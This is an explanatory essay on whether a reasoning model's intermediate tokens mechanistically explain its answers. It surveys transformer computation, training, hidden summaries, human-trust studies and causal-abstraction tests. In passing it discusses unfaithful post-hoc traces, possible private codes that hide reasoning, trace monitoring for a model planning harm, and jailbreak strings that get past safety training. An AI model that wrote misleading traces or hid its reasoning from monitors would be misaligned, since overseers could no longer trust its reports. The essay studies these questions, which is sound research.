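# Can a reasoning model's intermediate tokens count as a mechanistic explanation of its answer?

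## How a reasoning model gets from a question to an answer through intermediate tokens

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes which token is likely to come next. A token is typically a word, part of a word, a number or a punctuation mark. A reasoning model is a language model trained to produce many tokens before its final answer. The unedited tokens between the question and the answer are called the intermediate tokens, or the trace, and many researchers also call them the "chain of thought". A trace usually looks like someone working through a problem on paper, with attempts, checks and changes of plan, and readers easily take it for an account of how the model reached its answer. Judging whether it is one requires some knowledge of how a model produces tokens.

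### One forward pass

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that send every input token through the same stack of layers. A forward pass is one complete run through that stack. The description of a forward pass below roughly follows *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024).

The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position in the text. The vectors then pass through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, attention first moves information between positions. The model computes three vectors at every position, called a query, a key and a value. It compares each position's query with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, then averages the corresponding values, giving more weight to those whose keys match better. A small feed-forward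 network then transforms the vector at each position separately. Each step adds its result to the vector already at that position. The vectors computed along the way are the network's activations. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

The software then draws one token according to those probabilities. Because of this step, called sampling, the same question can lead to different texts on different runs.

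### The generation loop

A forward pass yields a single token. To produce a longer text, the software appends the new token to the input and runs the model again. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the loop as

S(k+1) = S(k) ⊕ M(S(k))

where S(0) is the user's question, M is one forward pass followed by sampling, and ⊕ means that the new token goes on the end of the sequence. Strictly speaking, M is not a function of the tokens alone, since sampling is random. Levy and colleagues deal with this by counting the random seed as part of the input.

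*Thinking*, a page in the developer documentation of the AI company Anthropic, uses the example of finding the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. Euclid's method finds it by repeated division. 1071 is 2 times 462 with remainder 147, then 462 is 3 times 147 with remainder 21, and 147 is exactly 7 times 21, so the answer is 21. Suppose a model generates these divisions as its trace and, for simplicity, that each number is one token. Once a pass produces "147", that token is part of the input to every later pass, so the pass that produces "21" can take 147 from the text instead of working it out again.

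Running the whole sequence through the network for every new token would repeat a lot of work, so in practice the software keeps a key-value cache. It stores the keys and values that each layer has computed for each position so far, so a new pass computes only the newest position and looks up the rest. The cache holds no information that is absent from the text. A position takes information only from itself and from earlier positions, so adding a token at the end does not change the keys and values before it. If someone deleted the cache halfway through an answer and fed in the token sequence again, the model would compute the same keys and values. Levy and colleagues call the trace the state of the computation because, as they put it, the tokens are the only thing that persists from one pass to the next.

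A later pass can use more than the words. The vectors stored at the position of "147" may contain more than the number, such as the result of a calculation that the model carried out there but never wrote out, and later positions can draw on that result through attention. The tokens up to that point and the network's weights determine what those vectors contain, but the vectors still help produce the answer, and a person reading the trace cannot see them.

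### Why extra tokens add computing power

Attention in a given layer takes its information from the output of the layer below. A calculation that stays inside the activations can therefore move between positions, but each step takes it up one layer, so it must end at the last layer. One pass cannot solve a problem that needs more successive steps than the network has layers, unless there is a shortcut. Sampling a token removes this limit, because the token enters the next pass at the bottom layer, and every layer can then process the result it encodes. The number of successive steps available to the model therefore grows with the length of the trace.

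A transformer that answers without intermediate tokens can solve only a small class of highly parallelizable problems. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) prove that a trace proportional in length to the input lets a transformer simulate any finite-state machine, and that traces of polynomial length let it solve exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Li and colleagues prove that with T intermediate tokens, a transformer of fixed depth can compute anything that a Boolean circuit with T logic gates can compute. A very short trace helps little, and Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem for which a logarithmic number of tokens would make a difference.

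These theorems concern what some setting of the weights could compute, and their constructions use somewhat idealised transformers, so they do not establish that a trained model uses its trace in this way. Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on four tasks. Modular addition is easy to do in parallel, but the other three tasks, such as composing a long series of permutations, seem to require one step after another. On these three, models without a trace needed a very large number of layers or failed, while models with a trace succeeded once they had more than a few layers.

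The depth of a pass may be less fixed in the newest systems. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* (2026) cites a report in The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can run an input through the same layers several times before it produces a token. Sebastian Raschka, who writes on machine learning, warns that the report may rest on a misunderstanding. He adds that reusing layers is not fundamentally different from having more of them, and does not by itself suppress a visible trace. If the report is right, the model would still produce one token at a time, but more of the computation would happen before each token, where no text records it, and the model might need fewer tokens.

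### How training shapes the trace

Ordinary language models can also produce intermediate steps if a user asks for them, but developers train reasoning models to do so, mainly by reinforcement learning. In this training, the model generates outputs, a procedure scores them, and an update makes high-scoring outputs more probable. OpenAI says its reasoning models learn this way to produce a long chain of thought before responding. The historical example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which published its method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

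DeepSeek first trained a model, R1-Zero, on problems with checkable answers. It was rewarded for correct answers, which a program checked by comparing the final answer to a mathematical problem with the known solution or by running the model's code against test cases. A second reward, with the same weight, was for putting the reasoning and the answer in separate pairs of tags. Neither reward depended on the content of the reasoning. During training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its reasoning traces grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens.

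During training, DeepSeek sampled 16 outputs for each question and gave each one an "advantage", which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 outputs end in the right answer, and the format reward is left aside, those 4 each get an advantage of about +1.7 and the other 12 get about −0.6. Each output's advantage applies to the whole output, including the trace, so a faulty step that precedes a right answer is reinforced as much as a sound one. Training of this kind therefore favours traces that tend to come before correct answers, whatever the reason.

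R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek intervened in the trace for the model it released as R1. It began with thousands of examples written in a conversational style, and it added a reward for the share of words in the trace that belonged to the target language, although its own tests showed that this reward slightly lowered performance. For general questions, the helpfulness reward considered only the final response, but the safety reward covered the trace as well. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) say in *Position*, a paper against treating intermediate tokens as thoughts, that there is typically no direct pressure on the trace. "Typically" seems right, because developers do sometimes apply such pressure, as DeepSeek did. R1's additional rewards made the trace more readable and less harmful, but none of them tested whether a step was correct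 or matched the computation inside the network.

### Raw traces and summaries

Most people who use a leading reasoning model never see its trace. As of late 2026, Anthropic offers no setting that returns the raw chain of thought of its Claude models. Developers can request a summary, but the newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2, return an empty field by default. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* states that the company does not expose raw reasoning tokens either, but provides summaries on request. A single response can use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of these tokens. The cloud company Vercel documents the same summary option for GPT-6 Astra. Google's *Gemini thinking* explains that Google's models also generate full "thoughts", but users can obtain only a summary of them.

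A summary is a poor substitute for the trace when explaining what produced the answer. At Anthropic, a different model writes the summary, and the model solving the problem never receives it. The summary is therefore not part of any S(k) in the loop and cannot have influenced the answer. The neat lines of division in Anthropic's example about 1071 and 462 are such a summary, and the tokens Claude generated may have looked quite different. Kambhampati and colleagues also distinguish summaries from traces and restrict their argument to the unfiltered tokens.

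The companies themselves have the raw text. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra mentions monitoring complete records of the model's work, including its chains of thought. Outside researchers mostly have to use models with downloadable weights, such as DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* tells developers how to pass on the raw trace, which the company withholds for its hosted models. Much of what outside researchers know about traces therefore comes from open models and may not carry over in every detail to the strongest closed ones.

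### Why tools for a single pass fit a trace poorly

With open weights, researchers can inspect a model's activations as well as its text. The field of mechanistic interpretability aims to use them to "reverse-engineer the algorithms implemented by neural networks" (*The Geometry of Thought*, 2026) in terms of features and circuits. A feature is a pattern in the activations that represents a property of the input, such as the language of a sentence. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out a recognisable operation. One well-known circuit involves the induction head, an attention component that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes the model more likely to repeat what followed it. To test an explanation of this kind, researchers change an activation and check whether the output changes as predicted.

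These methods were developed for single forward passes, and a long trace makes them harder to apply in several ways. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) contrast the deterministic pathways of one pass with the computation of a reasoning model, which samples from many possible traces. Their 2026 slides on the same work list serial depth as the first difficulty. The pass that produces the final answer may only copy a number already in the trace, so a perfect account of that pass would explain the copying but not how the number got there. *Directional Reasoning Trajectory Change (DRTC)* (2026) argues more generally that studying the last pass is often unhelpful because later tokens depend on earlier commitments.

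Because generation is random, a sentence that precedes the answer in one run may be missing from the next, even if both runs reach the same answer. A single trace is weak evidence of what the answer depended on, so Macar and colleagues generate many continuations from the same point.

Discrete tokens also complicate attribution. Many attribution methods use derivatives to estimate how much the output would change if an activation changed very slightly. This works within a single pass, because every operation is smooth or nearly so. Between passes, however, the model chooses a token, and ordinary derivatives can't be carried through that choice. A slight change in the activations usually leaves the token the same, but occasionally it produces a different one, which can change the rest of the trace.

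Finally, it is unclear how to divide a trace into parts. A transformer's layers, attention heads and positions are natural units for a single forward pass. A trace of ten thousand tokens could be divided into tokens, sentences, paragraphs or whole approaches to the problem, some of which the model later abandons. Macar and colleagues choose sentences and suggest that the chain of thought is to a reasoning model what activations are to a forward pass. The analogy is attractive, but it leaves open whether a sentence affects the later computation in the way its words suggest.

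Later passes may compute 21 from the number 147 in the trace, as the trace describes. In that case the trace is a cause of the answer and also describes how the model found it. But the tokens could help produce the answer in a way that has little to do with long division. The model could also carry out the divisions within its layers and report them correctly without using the reported numbers, or it could recall the answer from its training data and add the divisions because answers to such questions usually come with them. All four traces might be identical word for word, so reading a trace may not show whether it is a cause of the answer, a description of how the model produced it, both, or neither.

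## What a trace means to a reader and what it does for the model

The end-user semantics of a reasoning trace is what a person understands when reading it as ordinary language. The mechanistic semantics of a trace token is its role in the model's later computation, meaning what information later steps take from it and how they use that information. In a trace about greatest common divisors, for example, a reader understands "147" as a number, while later passes may take a value from that token and divide by it. Much of the disagreement about reasoning traces comes from confusing these two kinds of semantics, which need not match. A token may matter to the computation for a reason no reader would guess, and a sentence that looks like the turning point of an argument may have no effect on anything after it.

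### What the sceptics deny

In their position paper *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati and colleagues object to treating intermediate tokens as thoughts. They consider the habit wishful and poorly supported, and they think it gives users false confidence and may lead researchers into fruitless work. Their central claim, which is narrower than the title, is that a trace can make sense to a person but does not have to, so users cannot rely on a convincing trace when deciding whether to trust an answer. When a trace does read like sound reasoning, they suggest, this may be a "fortuitous coincidence" that arises because the training data contained similar passages.

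They exempt research on "why and how intermediate tokens help the model itself" from their objections, citing *Thought Anchors*, a 2025 study in which Paul Bogdan and colleagues measured which sentences of a trace matter. They also exempt messages that a model sends to other software, such as a request to run a search, because that software has to be able to interpret them. In *Beyond Semantics*, a 2025 paper from the same group, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues similarly concede that traces "may well have mechanistic interpretability properties", again citing Bogdan, but write that only anecdotal evidence supports end-user semantics.

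Most of the group's evidence comes from training experiments, including one in which models trained on traces from other mazes still performed well. These experiments mainly test trace validity, which is whether the steps are correct by the rules of the procedure they appear to follow. An invalid trace can still be indispensable to the answer. If a model writes "146" instead of "147" and a later pass divides by 146, the wrong step has determined what came next. Invalid traces therefore make it harder for a reader to judge an answer by its steps, but they show little about what the steps do for the model.

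Kambhampati and colleagues have a suggestion of their own about what the tokens do, which they call speculative. For a task T, there may be some additional text PA that makes the model more likely to succeed:

P(LLM(T + PA) solves T) > P(LLM(T) solves T)

On this view, training teaches the model to generate a suitable PA for each task. PA doesn't have to be readable to satisfy the inequality. The paper cites research on jailbreaks, in which strings that look like gibberish get a model past its safety training. This is a limited hypothesis about mechanistic semantics, because it would explain why a model writes the tokens but not identify what information later passes use from them.

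Two of the paper's recommendations go further than its argument. The authors ask researchers to stop "assuming (or looking for)" end-user semantics. They argue well against assuming it, but whether the two kinds of meaning coincide in a given model is an empirical question, and the research they exempt from this advice is how to answer it. They also think it is unwise to rely on traces for safety monitoring until there is more than circumstantial evidence that the tokens correspond to internal computations. Monitoring may need less than that, because someone trying to catch a model planning a theft needs the plan to appear in the trace, but doesn't need an accurate account of every step that led to it.

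### Tokens as the state of a computation

Levy and colleagues agree that the trace is not a faithful explanation and describe it instead as the state of the computation. In their analogy, you are in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds your memory resets to what it was when you came in, and between resets you can read the board and add one word. You stand for the model, the words for its tokens, and each ten-second interval for one forward pass. You would probably write down intermediate results, but you might do several sums in your head and write only the last one, or use abbreviations that nobody else would understand. Someone who read the board could easily misunderstand how you solved the problem.

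Their main example is a much simpler program, which computes the Catalan numbers. These occur in many counting problems, and each one depends on all those before it:

C(0) = 1, and C(n) = C(0)·C(n−1) + C(1)·C(n−2) + … + C(n−1)·C(0)

A program generates the sequence 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42 by taking the numbers so far at each call and appending the next one. The last call computes 1·14 + 1·5 + 2·2 + 5·1 + 14·1 = 42. The program needed every earlier number to compute 42, yet it would be odd to call "1, 1, 2, 5, 14" an explanation of how it did so. Levy and colleagues ask why a language model's intermediate steps should count as an explanation if these numbers don't.

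They use the example to show two errors. One is thinking that the text is complete, when the list contains the result of each call but none of the multiplications or additions. A program could also compute two numbers per call and write only the second, which would make the list 1, 5, 42.

A reader also cannot tell from the list which procedure produced it. Each Catalan number can also be computed by multiplying the previous one by 2(2n−1)/(n+1), so 42 is 14 times 3. A program that used this shortcut would write the same list but read only its last entry. The tokens would be identical, but their mechanistic semantics would differ. Changing an entry would distinguish the two programs. If someone replaced 14 with 15 before the last call, the program that adds products would return 44 and the one that uses the shortcut would return 45. A program that had memorised the sequence would still return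 42.

The other error is to assume that the model uses the text with the same meaning a reader gives it. Levy and colleagues describe a program that writes 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. It subtracts 10 from each number before calculating, adds 10 to the result, and subtracts 10 from the last entry before reporting 42. It works just as well as the original, but a reader who takes "24" at face value is wrong, because it stands for 14. In the same way, they argue, a phrase such as "I need to reconsider this approach" might encode something other than reconsideration.

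The two errors are not equally likely to matter in practice. Every trace is incomplete, because a forward pass involves far more computation than one token can record. The shifted list shows only that a private code is possible. Someone designed that program, so it doesn't show whether training ever produces anything like it in a language model.

### What happens at a token besides the token

Levy and colleagues correctly stress that only the tokens have to persist between passes. But later passes can also read the model's activations at earlier positions, and the whiteboard has no counterpart to these. The person in the room loses all mental arithmetic at each reset and has to redo it.

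In a closer analogy, each word on the board would have a page of notes beside it, written in a private script. Destroying the notes would do no harm, because the person would write exactly the same ones from the words on the board. But an investigator who wanted to know how the person reached the solution would have to read both the notes and the words.

Suppose that at the position of "147" the network's middle layers already divide 462 by 147 and get the remainder 21. A later pass could fetch 21 from that position. When the model wrote out the division, it would be reporting a result it had already computed. The mechanistic semantics of "147" would include being the place where 21 first became available, which no reader could discover from the written number. The number of layers limits how many successive steps can stay hidden, but the network can still do a lot of hidden computation in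 parallel.

This means that the trace is even less complete than the whiteboard comparison suggests, and that nobody can decode the state from the token sequence alone. To find out what "147" does, a researcher also needs the network's activations.

The same facts bear on a well-known passage in the position paper about the "aha moment" that DeepSeek highlighted in one of its model's traces, where the model seemed to suddenly realise something. Kambhampati and colleagues reply that a person's "aha" may indicate a sudden internal change, but that the model has no such internal state. They say the next pass differs from the one before only in having that one token added to its context.

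Adding "aha" changes the input by only one token, but one token can make a large difference, as "not" does when it reverses the meaning of a sentence. The new token creates a position where every layer computes activations from everything that came before, and later positions can attend to them. The activations at earlier positions may also have already encoded that something was wrong, which could be why "aha" became likely. A model can therefore have an internal state in the sense that matters here, even though the tokens and weights fully determine it.

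None of this shows that the "aha" marked a realisation. The model may have learned to put the word before corrections because people do, without the word helping to produce them. To find out, someone would have to compare the activations before and after the word, or remove it and see what the model writes instead.

### Reasons to expect shared meaning

Levy and colleagues also give the best argument against their own example of the shifted numbers. A reasoning model learns to predict a large amount of human writing before it learns to reason at length, and this may incline it to use words with their ordinary meanings. A private code would go against the patterns it has learned, or would take extra computation to write and read. They offer this as a hypothesis, and I find it plausible because the network can read "147" as 147 from the start, while a private code is useless until the network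 can both write and read it, and mostly produces mistakes when half-learned.

An experiment by Hao and colleagues (2026) offers some support. They inserted artificial snippets of reasoning into the traces of three reasoning models, and across 45,000 samples these hints reliably changed the models' outputs. A model that follows a hint it did not write must be interpreting it much as a human reader would. The models' own sentences might work differently, but a hint written by someone else would have little effect on a model that used its trace purely as a private code.

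Kambhampati and colleagues offer another explanation for why traces resemble human reasoning. Models may be imitating routines in their training data. They expect the resemblance to fade as developers train models more heavily for correct answers. Such training does not preserve a tidy style. The traces of DeepSeek's R1-Zero, for example, mixed English and Chinese, but a bilingual person could read much of that mixture, so it is weak evidence of a private code. Some researchers avoid the question of what the words mean by training models to pass on vectors instead.

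Even if the tokens meant the same thing to the reader and the model, the trace would not necessarily be a faithful explanation, one that accurately describes the computation that produced the answer. Levy and colleagues point out that the tokens would have to both carry what the next pass needs and describe how the model computes. If the next pass needs the number 147, writing down how it was found may not help the model continue.

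### Readable, used, both or neither

Whether part of a trace makes sense to a reader and whether the model uses it are independent, which gives four combinations:

| | Later passes use it | Later passes do not use it |
|---|---|---|
| **It makes sense to a reader** | "147", when the next division takes the remainder from the text | Correct divisions written out by a model that had already recalled the answer 21 |
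| **It does not make sense to a reader** | 11, 11, 12, 15, 24 as a list of Catalan numbers | A garbled phrase that has no effect on what follows |

The divisions in the top right cell are a post-hoc justification, meaning they support the answer but did not help produce it. This case is the most misleading because a reader who checks the divisions will find every step correct.

The claim that a trace explains an answer can mean several things, some much harder to establish than others. The weakest is that the trace affects the answer. Hao and colleagues' experiment supports this directly, and Kambhampati and colleagues accept that intermediate tokens change the probabilities of later tokens.

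A stronger claim is that individual steps carry identifiable values, as "147" may carry a remainder. To establish this, a researcher has to find the value that later passes take from a step and predict the effect of changing it. The step doesn't have to be readable. In the shifted Catalan list, "24" carries the value 14, and anyone who had worked out the code could predict the effect of changing "24".

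The strongest claim is that the trace is faithful, meaning that it correctly describes the computation. A faithful trace must get the operations right as well as the values. A program that wrote "14 times 3 is 42" but reached 42 by adding smaller products would report the right numbers and the wrong operation. Causal abstraction, a formal test of whether a simple causal model correctly describes a more detailed system, is designed for such claims.

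The sceptics object to the strongest claim. Kambhampati and colleagues say no one is entitled to assume it, and Levy and colleagues say it is not true of traces in general. Neither paper denies that steps can carry values, which the idea of a trace as state more or less presupposes.

### What readers take from a trace

A gap between the two kinds of meaning would do little harm if readers were suspicious of traces, and several experiments have tested whether they are. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) recruited 125 people with a high-school education. Each judged eight AI answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The problems were meant to be too hard for participants to check themselves. Half the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for each correct judgement. One group saw only the answers,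 while the others also saw DeepSeek-R1's raw trace, a summary of it, or arguments that a different model had written afterwards.

| What participants saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Raw trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

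In the study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw the raw trace accepted more of the right answers and about the same share of the wrong ones, so their judgement improved somewhat. Only the one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers, and with 25 people in each group, that difference of about four points could easily be chance. These results do not support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that traces make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. They also do not support the position paper's claim that the study shows people who see a trace or a summary are more likely to accept wrong answers.

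Other results from the study are more concerning. When participants said a trace had helped them understand how the model reached its answer, they had accepted the answer 86.7% of the time, and only 55.8% of their judgements were correct. The one-sided arguments were also the most popular explanation of how the AI had reached its answer, even though the model that wrote them had played no part in producing the answers. Participants found these arguments helpful in 83% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the raw traces.

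Larger studies find that visible reasoning raises trust without making people more accurate. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) gave 559 people ten logic problems and an AI assistant whose answers were sometimes wrong. People who saw a summary of the reasoning trusted the assistant more than people who saw only its answers, but they did no better on the problems. People who saw full traces did worse. However, those traces came from a different model, and participants had to press a button to see that model's answer, so the traces may not have caused the worse performance. In *Seeing the reasoning* (2026), a smaller fact-checking study with 68 participants, correct rationales and expressions of certainty both increased trust.

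People also miss flaws in reasoning when they like the conclusion. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people a model's moral judgement of a situation, along with step-by-step reasoning that contained deliberately inserted errors. Participants noticed about two thirds of the contradictions and invented details, but only 39% of the missing necessary steps. Their trust correlated strongly with their agreement with the verdict (0.82). The researchers had constructed these chains, which were far tidier than raw traces, but people's difficulty in noticing missing steps is still relevant because every trace is incomplete.

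Raw traces are also tiring to read. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) had 100 people rate four kinds of trace for questions about overlapping dates. R1's traces scored lowest for interpretability, at 3.39 out of 5, and highest for mental effort, at 4.59. Short traces built by a rule-based program scored well above 4 for interpretability. But when the researchers trained smaller models on each kind of trace, all but one of the models answered most accurately after training on R1's. The traces that best help a model learn are evidently not the ones people find clearest. Length may partly explain the difference, since R1's long traces give a model more tokens to compute with and a reader more text to get through.

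A format that people like does not necessarily help them check an answer. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) compared six ways of presenting reasoning in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* Participants preferred formats organised around plans or subproblems, but plain chains of thought were better for checking the output. The preferred formats led people to report more errors in traces that had none.

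The experiment closest to mechanistic semantics tested whether people can tell which steps depend on which. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) took traces that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B had written for grade-school arithmetic problems. They removed one sentence at a time and had the model regenerate a later sentence, always choosing the most probable token to avoid random variation. If the new sentence differed clearly in meaning from the original, they counted the original as dependent on the removed sentence. Then they showed 80 people a target sentence and four earlier ones, and asked them to pick the only one that the target depended on by this test.

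Participants were right 29% of the time, when guessing would have given 25%, and nobody reached 50%. On questions where at least half of them chose the same answer, that answer was right only 40% of the time. They scored 37.8% on R1's traces and 20.9% on Qwen's. The Qwen score is slightly below chance, which suggests that the wording of those traces misled them.

One question, about a man who runs 60-metre sprints, shows what the test measures. The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." One option restates the problem, including the distance, but the correct option is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that sentence, the model began to discuss what it should find first. Removing the restatement made no such difference, presumably because the model could still read the distance in the question. This is overdetermination, where several routes each suffice for a result,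 so blocking one changes nothing. Readers who chose the restatement may have correctly identified one place the model could get the number, and been wrong only about what led it to mention the number at that point.

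## What would show that a trace mechanistically explains an answer

Levy and colleagues removed a sentence from a trace, and the model then wrote something different. This shows that the sentence had an effect, but not how it had that effect or whether the trace described it correctly. A mechanistic explanation has to cover both, and philosophers of science have worked out in some detail what such an explanation requires.

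### Mechanisms in the philosophy of science

Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking about mechanisms*, describe mechanisms as "entities and activities, organized such that they are productive of regular changes". When one nerve cell signals to another, the entities include the cells, the transmitter molecules and the receptors, and the activities include releasing, diffusing and binding. Explaining the signal means saying which parts do what and how each stage brings about the next. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*, the paper drew together several earlier lines of work and became a focal point for this approach.

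In a trace, the entities would be the written steps or the activations at their positions, and the activities would be operations such as adding 30. A bare list of intermediate results, such as the Catalan numbers, is an incomplete mechanism because it leaves out the activities.

According to the philosopher James Woodward, X is a cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y, where an intervention alters X without affecting Y by any other path. A barometer's needle predicts rain, but moving the needle does not make it rain. A trace could likewise predict an answer without causing it if the model reached the answer first and then wrote steps to match. To find out, a researcher has to change the steps and keep the question the same, because a new question could change the answer even if the steps had no effect on it.

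Carl Craver later proposed a test, called mutual manipulability, for whether something is a working part of a mechanism. Changing the part should change what the whole mechanism does, and changing what the whole does should change the part. A post-hoc justification meets only the second condition. The model writes different steps when asked a different question, but editing those steps doesn't change its answer. Many people find a trace convincing because its steps fit the question so closely, but a post-hoc justification also fits the question.

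### A definition written for neural networks

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define mechanistic interpretability as the search for explanations that are model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. An ontic explanation refers to things that exist in the network, not convenient fictions. A causal-mechanistic explanation gives a chain from cause to effect with no unexplained gaps. A model-level explanation covers only the neural network, and not sampling or the generation loop, which they treat as part of the "system".

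Ayonrinde and Jaburi class reading a chain of thought as a system-level explanation, which their definition excludes from mechanistic interpretability. This exclusion doesn't settle much, because they call the restriction to models a historical accident and say that a causal-mechanistic approach to whole systems is conceivable. They also expect model-level explanations to fall short for systems that use extra computation in a loop. A reasoning model produces its answer through such a loop, so any full explanation of the answer has to be system-level. The other three conditions apply unchanged to that explanation.

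Ayonrinde and Jaburi also separate two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps match the model's internal ones. They measure the second kind by comparing the activations implied by the explanation with the real activations at each layer. No trace could pass that test, because traces contain no information about layers. The ban on gaps is also too strict if taken literally. A step such as "511 + 30 = 541" leaves out how the network adds, but every explanation leaves out some detail. A person can explain a sum done on an abacus without describing the friction of the beads. The criterion should allow an explanation to leave things out but not to get them wrong.

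### Testing a trace as a causal model

Causal abstraction is such a criterion. According to *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023), a simple causal model correctly describes a complicated system if intervening on matching parts of the two has matching results. The simple model can leave out parts of the system and still be correct. So the incompleteness that Levy and colleagues found in every trace doesn't by itself rule out a trace as a mechanistic explanation.

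An example in *Schrödinger’s CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, 2026) shows how to apply this to a trace. A model has to add 111 and 435. Its trace splits 435 into 400, 30 and 5, and continues "111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546".

The researcher first reads the trace as a graph of variables, in which each variable depends on earlier ones:

A = 111 + 400 = 511

B = A + 30 = 541

C = B + 5 = 546

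answer = C

The alignment then assigns each variable its own part of the network and specifies how to translate the state of that part into a value. The simplest alignment assigns A to the token "511" and translates the token into the number 511. (Each number counts as one token here.) Another option is to assign A to some of the activations at that position.

Then the researcher intervenes on both. In an interchange intervention, the new value comes from another run. For the question 111 + 535, A would be 611, so the researcher sets A to 611 in the graph and replaces "511" with "611" in the original trace. In the graph, B becomes 641, and C and the answer become 646. If the trace describes the model's computation correctly, the model should now write the same numbers. Other edits have their own predictions:

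| Edit to the trace | B | C | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 541 | 546 | 546 |
| 511 becomes 611, and the model writes the rest | 641 | 646 | 646 |
| 511 becomes 611, but 541 stays as it was | 541 (held fixed) | 546 | 546 |
| 541 becomes 641 | 641 (set by the edit) | 646 | 646 |
| 546 becomes 646 | 541 | 646 (set by the edit) | 646 |

Finally, the researcher repeats this for many sums and calculates the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of interventions on which the network and the graph give the same output. If the network produces the number the graph predicts on 150 of 200 interventions, the accuracy is 75%. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that the graph exactly abstracts the network at 100% and approximately abstracts it at lower scores.

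The score depends heavily on which interventions it includes. A model that ignored its trace and added 111 and 435 directly would answer 546 in every row of the table, so it would agree with the graph in the first and third rows. Geiger and colleagues note that if the replacement value always comes from the same input, the measure reduces to ordinary accuracy. An edit is informative only if the trace and a rival account imply different results. For example, a model that skips B and adds 35 to A to get C would give 646 after the edit in the second row, just as the trace implies. The edit in the fourth row would distinguish this model from the trace, because changing 541 would not change its value for C.

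The alignment also requires choosing whether a repeated number is one variable or two. The number 511 occurs twice in the trace, as the result of the first addition and as the start of the next. Kang and colleagues treat every written number as a separate variable, so their graph has 17 variables, and the second 511 is a copy of the first. Someone who treats both as the single variable A has to change both, since changing only one would give A two values at once. Kang and colleagues found that editing one copy and editing both had very different results.

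Researchers can run the same test on activations by copying them from the position of "611" in the other run. This is activation patching, which Geiger and colleagues treat as another name for an interchange intervention. But those activations may also hold a result the model has not yet written, such as the total, 111 + 535 = 646. Patching would then produce the predicted answer even if the later passes did no addition. A better source for the activations is a run on 111 + 527, where A is also 611 but the total is 638. The model will then answer 646 if it adds 30 and 5 to the patched value, or 638 if it copies a total computed in advance.

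Traces less tidy than this one raise two difficulties. First, Geiger and colleagues leave probability out of their theory, but reasoning models sample their tokens, so researchers have to either take the most probable token each time or compare distributions of answers. Second, many sentences do not state a value. If a trace recommends a hotel because it is near the station, a reader can at least predict that moving the hotel across town should make the recommendation less likely. Predicting the effect of deleting "Hmm, let me think again" is much harder. Kang and colleagues assume that every well-formed piece of reasoning implies one or more causal models, which is reasonable for arithmetic but less so for looser prose.

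### How much of the effect passes through the trace

Causal abstraction tests whether the steps work together as described. Mediation analysis is coarser and measures how much of the question's effect on the answer passes through the trace. Geiger and colleagues show that mediation analysis is a special case of causal abstraction with only three variables, which here are the question, the trace and the answer.

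Let x be a question and x′ a changed version of it, perhaps with a hint added. T(x) is the trace that the model writes for x. Y(x, t) is a numerical score for the answer that the model gives when it sees question x followed by trace t, and E stands for the average over many runs. The total effect of changing the question is

E[Y(x′, T(x′))] − E[Y(x, T(x))]

The indirect effect, which passes through the trace, is

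E[Y(x, T(x′))] − E[Y(x, T(x))]

and the direct effect, which does not, is

E[Y(x′, T(x))] − E[Y(x, T(x))]

To measure the indirect effect, a researcher asks the changed question, pastes the resulting trace after the original question and lets the model answer. To measure the direct effect, the researcher pastes the original trace after the changed question. Suppose the original question x is 111 + 435, the changed question x′ is 111 + 535, and Y is the number the model answers. The total effect is 100. If the model takes its answer from the trace, the indirect effect is 100 and the direct effect is 0. If it ignores the trace and adds the numbers in the question, the direct effect is 100 and the indirect effect is 0.

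Mixed cases are probably more common. For example, a model might choose B on a multiple-choice question in 20% of runs, and in 70% when the user adds a hint that the answer is B. When given the original question with a trace from a hinted run, it might choose B 60% of the time, and when given the hinted question with a trace from an unhinted run, 30%. The hint's indirect effect, through the trace, is then 40 percentage points (60 − 20), and its direct effect is 10 (30 − 20), which add up to the total effect of 50.

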